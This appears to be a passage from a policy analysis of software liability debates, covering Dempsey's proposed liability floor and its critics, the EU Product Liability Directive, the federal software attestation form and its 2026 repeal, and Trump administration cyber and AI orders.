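Critics of the floor argue that familiar types of flaw can still be hard to avoid. Jeff Williams helped create the OWASP Top Ten, a list of common security problems in web applications that Dempsey cites as a possible source for the floor. Resilient Cyber quotes Williams as saying that every type of vulnerability has examples ranging "from completely obvious to insanely complex", and that he found it difficult to blame a developer for the complex ones. Robert Graham, the founder of Errata Security, made the same objection to one of Dempsey's examples, path traversal. According to Bradbury, Graham said that programmers understand this flaw well but find it extremely difficult to eliminate.

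Dempsey's best reply is that CISA would choose only concrete weaknesses. This works for default passwords, which a software maker can easily find and remove. It works less well for path traversal, because a company could test thoroughly, miss one obscure case and still be automatically liable, with no safe harbor. CISA could limit the path traversal entry to cases that standard testing tools detect, which would be fairer to software makers but would mean the floor covered fewer attacks.

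Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, more broadly doubts that a central agency can set software standards. Choi (2024), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, examined the agency's record. Congress told NIST in 1965 to develop uniform federal computing standards. It published only 27 in the first decade, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape and geographic codes, and each new one took three to five years. The pace later increased, but Congress then reduced NIST's role, and nearly all of the standards have since been withdrawn. Encryption was the main exception, which Choi attributes to the task being narrow. NIST now publishes flexible frameworks that permit a wide range of practices. Choi concludes that there may be no single reasonable standard of care for software, and that if the government's leading standards agency has retreated from uniform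 rules, lawmakers should be wary of them too.

Choi and Dempsey largely agree about NIST's frameworks. Dempsey can answer that his floor does not depend on them and consists of narrow rules, which Choi found NIST could write. Choi's criticism applies more strongly to the safe harbor, because someone would have to turn a flexible framework into definite requirements. Dempsey admitted that this would "require a little more work", which is optimistic given the history Choi describes.

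Sharma and Zipursky's approach would avoid much of this work. They argue that courts already know how to judge complex design decisions and could do so for software without an official list. Dempsey adopts their test for flaws above the floor, so he disagrees with them mainly about how often courts should use it. He has the better argument on common flaws, since there is little reason to make each victim of SQL injection pay experts to prove that the flaw was avoidable. For unusual flaws, his proposal would be nearly as unpredictable as theirs, except for companies that could show they qualified for the safe harbor.

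### Which losses should count?

Most of this debate concerns the standard of care. Maia Hamin and colleagues at the Atlantic Council reviewed 123 articles for *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024), which appeared the same month as Dempsey's paper. They examined a wider set of choices: what should create liability, which software a law should cover, who should enforce it, and what happens when users fail to install updates. Dempsey answers the first question in unusual detail, combining a product standard, a test for courts and a process standard. He says much less about users and about limits on who can recover damages.

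Musser, also the lead author of the 2023 report on attacks against AI, considers this a serious gap in nearly all such proposals. He compares two disasters that each caused roughly $10 billion in losses. In the NotPetya attack of 2017, Russian-backed hackers inserted malicious code into the products of a small Ukrainian accounting software company, which probably could not have stopped them. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world by releasing a faulty update, apparently without proper testing. Most liability proposals would expose the Ukrainian company to lawsuits but not CrowdStrike, because no attacker exploited its mistake.

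Dempsey's safe harbor might protect the Ukrainian company, but his requirement that an attacker exploit the flaw seems to exclude CrowdStrike's customers. He wrote that he wanted liability only for "some especially consequential" flaws. That is a reason to limit liability, but it does not explain why a failure without an attacker should count as less consequential. Musser also warns that the distinction could lead companies to rush out untested updates to fix minor vulnerabilities, since they would be liable for the vulnerabilities but not for the damage from a bad update.

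The distinction is especially hard to apply to AI. If tape on a stop sign confuses a self-driving car, it is unclear whether the car's software has a vulnerability or just makes mistakes in unusual conditions. Dempsey's earlier work on AI treats such tricks as security problems, and on that view a victim could sue. A court might disagree if it considered the tape an ordinary road hazard.

Musser would limit who can sue instead of which flaws count. Only customers with a contract or a similarly close relationship with the software maker could recover damages, much as clients can sue a lawyer for malpractice. He criticizes Dempsey for mentioning only in passing that Congress should abolish the economic loss rule, which exists partly to prevent a single mistake from creating unlimited liability to strangers. This criticism is fair, but Dempsey has business customers in mind, so he could accept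 Musser's limit without giving up much.

The attacks on MOVEit, a file transfer program from Progress Software, showed how much a software maker could owe. Attackers breached more than 600 organizations and exposed information on more than 40 million people, according to Dark Reading's *Software Security* (2024). Progress told investors that it intended to claim the full $15 million of its cyber insurance, which is less than 40 cents for each person affected.

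Under a liability law, Woods writes in *Software Liability and Insurance* (2024), insurers would compensate victims and defend software makers in court, and they might also guide their clients toward safer development. Insurance makes it more likely that victims receive something, but it weakens the incentive to write secure code unless careless companies pay higher premiums. Dempsey's floor could help insurers set those premiums by giving them a definite list to check. The floor would not limit the size of a judgment. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2019, proposed a cap of 15 percent of a company's revenue, as Musser (2025) notes in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*.

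Companies might respond to these risks by releasing less software. Graham says the only way to make software more secure is to "dramatically increase its cost" and write less of it. Dempsey replies that clear rules help innovation because companies can plan around them. This is plausible for the floor, but the design-defect test is much less predictable, and small companies may struggle to afford the practices the safe harbor requires. Dempsey's answer also addresses predictability more than cost. If Graham is right about the cost, customers would pay more for software, and the question would be whether they saved more than that through smaller losses from attacks.

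### The EU directive and machine-checked proofs

The European Union has already extended liability to software through its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that a product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer cannot escape liability by contract. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used the property only for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim did not use for professional purposes at all.

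Slashdot's *Can the EU Hold Software Makers Liable For Negligence?* quotes a Lawfare newsletter that compared the EU's approach to "rolling a hand grenade" down the road. The directive may have only a modest effect on business software, because it does not cover companies' losses or purely financial losses. The retailer in the illustration could recover nothing under it, whereas Dempsey designed his proposal mainly for such customers.

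AI may also make the design-defect test stricter by making secure software cheaper to produce, since an alternative design is reasonable only if it does not cost much more. For example, AI models could make machine-checked proofs much cheaper by writing them. In such a proof, a computer verifies every step of a mathematical argument that a program has a certain property. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4, this way, which is far too expensive for most software.

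If AI makes these proofs routine, a customer could argue that a software maker should have used them, and CISA might have to add them to the practices the safe harbor requires. But each proof covers only certain properties of the program. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error, for example, would not rule out the timing flaw in the retailer's payment software.

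## Federal purchasing rules and executive orders, 2024 to 2026

Dempsey's liability plan needs an act of Congress, but the government doesn't need one to set conditions for the software it buys. Software makers generally prefer to sell the same product to everyone, so a condition in federal contracts can also improve the software private customers use. Dempsey has increasingly relied on this argument since 2024. He first tried to strengthen a purchasing rule from the Biden administration and then proposed a different one.

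### The attestation form

The Biden rule was a response to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers entered federal agencies through a tampered software update. As Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* explains, the government wanted a standard way to judge its software suppliers. In 2021 President Biden ordered NIST to identify development practices that make software more secure, and NIST updated its Secure Software Development Framework. OMB then told agencies to use only software whose maker had signed an attestation that it followed certain practices from the framework. CISA and OMB issued the attestation form in early 2024. The requirement took effect that June for critical software, with other software to follow in September.

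In *Making Attestation Work for Software Security*, Dempsey, Lipner and Lewis (2024) supported the program but thought the form was too weak. Steven Lipner had created Microsoft's secure development program, and James Lewis worked at CSIS, a Washington think tank. They noted that the form covered only some of NIST's practices, leaving out threat modeling (working out how someone might attack a design) and root cause analysis (tracing each flaw to the mistake behind it). CISA had also added caveats that were not in NIST's framework. For example, a software maker had to make only a "good-faith effort" to keep its sources of code trustworthy, and had to encrypt credentials only "to the extent feasible".

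A company that could not meet even these terms could still sell to the government if it filed a plan listing the missing practices and what it was doing about the risk. OMB set no deadline for compliance. The Pentagon's experience suggested that signed promises alone would achieve little. Since 2016 most of its contractors had attested that they applied 110 security controls to sensitive information, but every investigation by the department's inspector general had found contractors that did not.

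Dempsey and colleagues wanted the form to cover every applicable practice in the framework, without the caveats. They also wanted software makers to "show their work", for instance by naming the tools they used to check code and the warnings they required to be fixed. The government would publish the attestations in a searchable database, so that customers could compare companies and researchers could study whether the practices reduced flaws. Companies that broke their promises could temporarily lose the right to sell to the government.

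The article says "at least one" of its authors did not think rules about process would be enough. Dempsey made this his main criticism in 2025. The form required a software maker to use multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, where its own programmers worked. It did not cover whether the finished product offered customers the same protection.

Biden signed another cybersecurity order on January 16, 2025, four days before he left office. It directed agencies to develop contract terms requiring software makers to submit evidence for their attestations, and CISA to set up a program to check that the forms were complete. Dempsey thought asking for evidence was logical, but the evidence would still have been about how the software was developed.

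### The case to the Trump administration

A month later, in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, Dempsey addressed an administration that had promised to repeal its predecessor's regulations. MAGA stands for President Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again". Dempsey still thought software makers should be liable to private customers, but he wrote that the government need not wait for a statute. It could start with industrial control systems and the software it bought for itself. He tied this to the administration's aims of competing with China, cutting government waste and promoting innovation.

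Dempsey pointed out that the government was on track to spend $5 billion replacing Chinese-made switches in American phone networks, under laws that Trump had signed in his first term. Yet there was no indication that Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into those networks, had used a back door in Chinese equipment. Dempsey blamed flaws in American and allied products and the phone companies' poor security. The spending would be wasted if attackers could get in through the new equipment. He suggested revising the existing directives for pipelines and railroads so that, after a possibly long transition, operators could not buy new products that lacked available protections against common flaws.

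Dempsey also argued that the government wastes money by buying a great deal of flawed software and then paying again when attackers exploit it. A purchasing rule also had a precedent with Republican support. The campaign against Chinese switches began with a ban on Pentagon purchases of services that used them.

Dempsey answered the usual objection that regulation stifles innovation by saying that large software companies were innovating in features but not in security. Of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's 2024 list of the most dangerous, 21 were also on the 2023 list. Many of these come from old programming languages, such as C, that let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Google estimated that such memory errors accounted for 75 percent of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a fix existed. Newer languages such as Rust prevent these errors. Google put 1.5 million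 lines of Rust into a 2022 version of Android and found no memory-safety flaws in that code.

Dempsey acknowledged that a quick switch to such languages was unrealistic. Google alone had hundreds of millions of lines of older code in use, and researchers there and at Apple had concluded that rewriting code on that scale was impractical. He wanted companies in this position to take partial steps, such as sandboxing, which confines each part of a program so that a flaw in one part does less damage.

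SQL injection has a more complete remedy. Companies have traditionally told programmers to check user input everywhere it might reach a database, but a programmer who forgets even once creates a vulnerability. Google's engineers instead changed the database interface so that it accepts commands only as a special type of value rather than as ordinary text. Programmers cannot build this value from untrusted input. Google found that this design nearly eliminated SQL injection in the software that used it.

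This improves on Dempsey's 2024 proposal because it partly answers critics who said that even familiar flaws are hard to avoid. A company does not need perfect programmers if its tools make the mistake nearly impossible. But this answer works only where such tools exist. Path traversal, the example Robert Graham had challenged, is not listed separately among the flaws Dempsey wanted the government to exclude in 2025.

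### A purchasing rule about the product

Dempsey's alternative begins with a short list of flaws, which he took mainly from CISA's "bad practices". A software maker would attest that its product does not insert users' text directly into database queries or operating system commands, has no default passwords, and contains no vulnerability that attackers are known to exploit, including in its open-source components. It would also attest that the product supports multi-factor authentication and can record evidence of a break-in.

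The software maker would choose how to meet these requirements. It would be liable if the government later found one of the listed weaknesses in the product and an available technique could have eliminated it.

If an attacker stole an agency's records through SQL injection, for example, the agency would show that the program put users' text into a database query and that a safer interface would have prevented this. It would not have to examine how the software maker trained its programmers or how often it tested the code.

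The rule resembles the floor in his 2024 proposal, but liability is less automatic because the software maker can argue that no suitable technique was available. Dempsey conceded that the answer "may be very context dependent". A company with 20-year-old code would say that a technique suited to a new program does not suit its own, and the parties would again argue about what is reasonable. He also did not specify whether a software maker would owe the government its losses, a penalty or both. A hospital or retailer that bought the same program would get a safer product but no right to compensation.

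The plan also depends on the government's willingness to turn products down. In July 2025 Dempsey compared the government to JPMorgan Chase, a large customer that had been unable to get secure software on its own, but he wrote that the government has "the power to refuse to purchase" inadequate products. An agency that runs on one company's operating system and email cannot easily use that legal power. A long transition, which he suggested for pipelines and railroads, would make the threat to stop buying more believable. He criticized the Biden administration for never announcing even a gradual end to purchases of software with common, avoidable flaws.

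### Trump's June 2025 order

On June 6, 2025, Trump signed *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation’s Cybersecurity*, his first cybersecurity order since returning to office. It amended Biden's January order, deleting some passages and rewording others. The result was so hard to follow that Dempsey prepared a marked-up copy. He counted 58 actions that Biden had required of agencies and found that Trump had kept 39.

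Most news coverage was about the repeals. Trump kept the attestation but removed the plans for software makers to submit evidence and for CISA to check the forms. He also dropped measures that encouraged agencies to accept digital identity documents, and a requirement that they use available quantum-resistant encryption products. Dempsey thought Biden's identity measures had been so cautious that little was lost by repealing them. He found the encryption repeal hard to understand, since Trump had kept the passage warning that a quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use.

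The actions Trump kept included better management of open-source software, encrypted email connections, and security requirements for civilian government satellites. From January 2027, any internet-connected consumer device that agencies bought was to carry the Cyber Trust Mark, a federal security label. NIST was to update its development framework by December 1, 2025, to address the security of software itself. Dempsey had little hope for the update and cited Bryan Choi's research on NIST's retreat from firm standards.

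The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes a sharper break. Earlier administrations had tried to concentrate responsibility for cybersecurity in the federal government, while Trump's order shifted some of it to industry and removed some. The two readings are compatible because Dempsey's count shows how much of the text survived, but gives a rule on email encryption the same weight as a program for checking software makers' promises.

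Dempsey called the repealed software provisions "modest" because they would have improved a process that did not measure security. The White House said the provisions had favored compliance checklists over real investment in security, and Dempsey wrote that it was "not wrong". As evidence, he cited Microsoft, which he thought probably had the industry's most robust development practices. Its monthly patch release in May 2025 still fixed 70 vulnerabilities in Windows and related products, including six that Microsoft rated critical and five that attackers were already exploiting.

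These figures show that good practices do not guarantee a secure product, but not how many more flaws Microsoft would have had without them, or how many of the 70 Dempsey's own rule would have prevented. Dempsey himself wrote that such practices "almost certainly" produce more secure software. His view of the repeals is somewhat at odds with the 2024 article's call for software makers to show their work. Biden's order would have been a step in that direction, although the evidence would have gone to the government and not to the public.

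In the June order, Trump kept a requirement that agencies include flaws in AI software in their existing vulnerability management. Dempsey noted that he and Grotto had recommended this in 2021. But Trump repealed measures to promote the use of AI in cyber defense, a decision Dempsey also found "difficult to understand". AI can help defenders sort through alerts, find vulnerabilities in code and manage networks, and he thought it made sense for the government to support and use it.

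### Contracts for military bases

Dempsey next applied the purchasing argument to the utilities that serve military bases. In *The Pentagon's Operational Technology Problem*, Dempsey and Grotto (2025) wrote that Congress and regulators were unlikely to close the gaps in security rules for these utilities soon, but that the Pentagon could set requirements in its own contracts. The electricity contracts they examined had security terms for the utilities' office networks but none for the devices that control physical equipment.

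The military has spent billions of dollars so that bases can run without the public grid, for 14 days in the case of Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. But the contractor that built Camp Lejeune's system installed Chinese-made batteries with internet connections, which created a new vulnerability. In January 2026 Dempsey told the Lawfare podcast that, under the Pentagon's construction criteria, builders should not connect control systems to office networks but should "be careful" if they do.

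Dempsey and Grotto recommended that the Pentagon first inventory devices and connections, then write specific requirements into its utility contracts. They suggested starting from an existing industry standard for control systems. On the podcast, Dempsey said purchasing power is the only tool the government has if Congress does not act, but he called it "a potentially strong lever". Grotto added that the government would have to pay for the extra security, because many water utilities have almost no money to spare.

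Their model was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a program that checks whether defense contractors apply the 110 controls they promise. Trump's first administration began it in 2020, and Dempsey urged him in February 2025 to protect it from industry opposition. But the Pentagon has since suspended the program's second phase, which was due to start on November 10, 2026, according to Alston & Bird's *The Digital Download* (2026). That phase would have introduced more formal assessments for many contractors. Contractors must still protect the information, but the suspension delays the outside checks meant to catch false promises.

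### The end of the attestation requirement

In 2024 Dempsey and his co-authors expected attestation to be a permanent part of government purchasing. It lasted about a year and a half, until January 23, 2026, when OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) canceled the two memoranda that had required agencies to collect the attestation form.

OMB justified the change by calling the process "unproven and burdensome" and saying that it put compliance ahead of real security. It also said the old policy had ignored insecure hardware and distracted agencies from setting requirements that suited their own needs. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and adopt security policies that match their risks. They may continue to use the form and may require a list of a program's components, but neither is mandatory.

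The word "unproven" is fair, since Dempsey and his co-authors themselves called the program an experiment. The public database they wanted would have helped researchers judge the results. OMB's complaint about compliance is also close to Dempsey's, but he wanted to replace promises about process with promises about the product, and OMB set no common requirement of either kind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a standard, government-wide approach. An agency could now put Dempsey's list into its own contracts, but it would have much less bargaining power than the whole government.

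OMB also referred agencies to NIST's framework as an optional resource. The memorandum linked to the version NIST published in 2022, although the deadline for updating it had passed.

### The 2026 strategy and the order on AI

In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, the White House promises to remove "burdensome, ineffective regulations" so that companies can innovate and respond quickly to threats. It warns against reducing cyber defense to "a costly checklist". It also promises to "address liability", but does not say whose. The phrase appears in a sentence about easing regulation of industry, so it probably does not mean new liability for software makers. Mayer Brown (2026) likewise contrasts the strategy with Biden's attempt to shift liability to them.

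Some of the strategy is closer to what Dempsey had asked for. It supports quantum-resistant encryption and AI tools for network defense, and he had questioned the 2025 repeals in both areas. It also calls for moving away from products made by foreign adversaries, but does not address his point that attackers also get in through flaws in Western products. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) notes that the strategy mostly announces priorities and leaves the details to later orders.

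One such order followed on June 2, after new AI models, the best known being Anthropic's Mythos, proved able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Tews (2026), in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, that an earlier draft had proposed a voluntary 90-day testing period before developers released their most capable models. Critics thought this far too long for a fast-moving industry, and the final order reduced it to 30 days.

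In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump wrote that advanced AI strengthens the country but raises new national security concerns, and that his administration refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at cyber operations to qualify. Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under the order's terms, nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license.

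It also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Members, who take part voluntarily, coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones they find, and decide which patches are most urgent. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. According to AEI's *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?*, it builds on a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated vulnerability handling since 1988.

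Gold Eagle therefore uses AI within an existing system for managing vulnerabilities, and it may help software makers fix flaws faster. The order creates no penalty for selling a product with an avoidable flaw. The order's tests of AI models measure what a model could do to other systems, not how well the model itself resists attack. In 2023, Dempsey criticized OpenAI's work on GPT-4 for the same omission.
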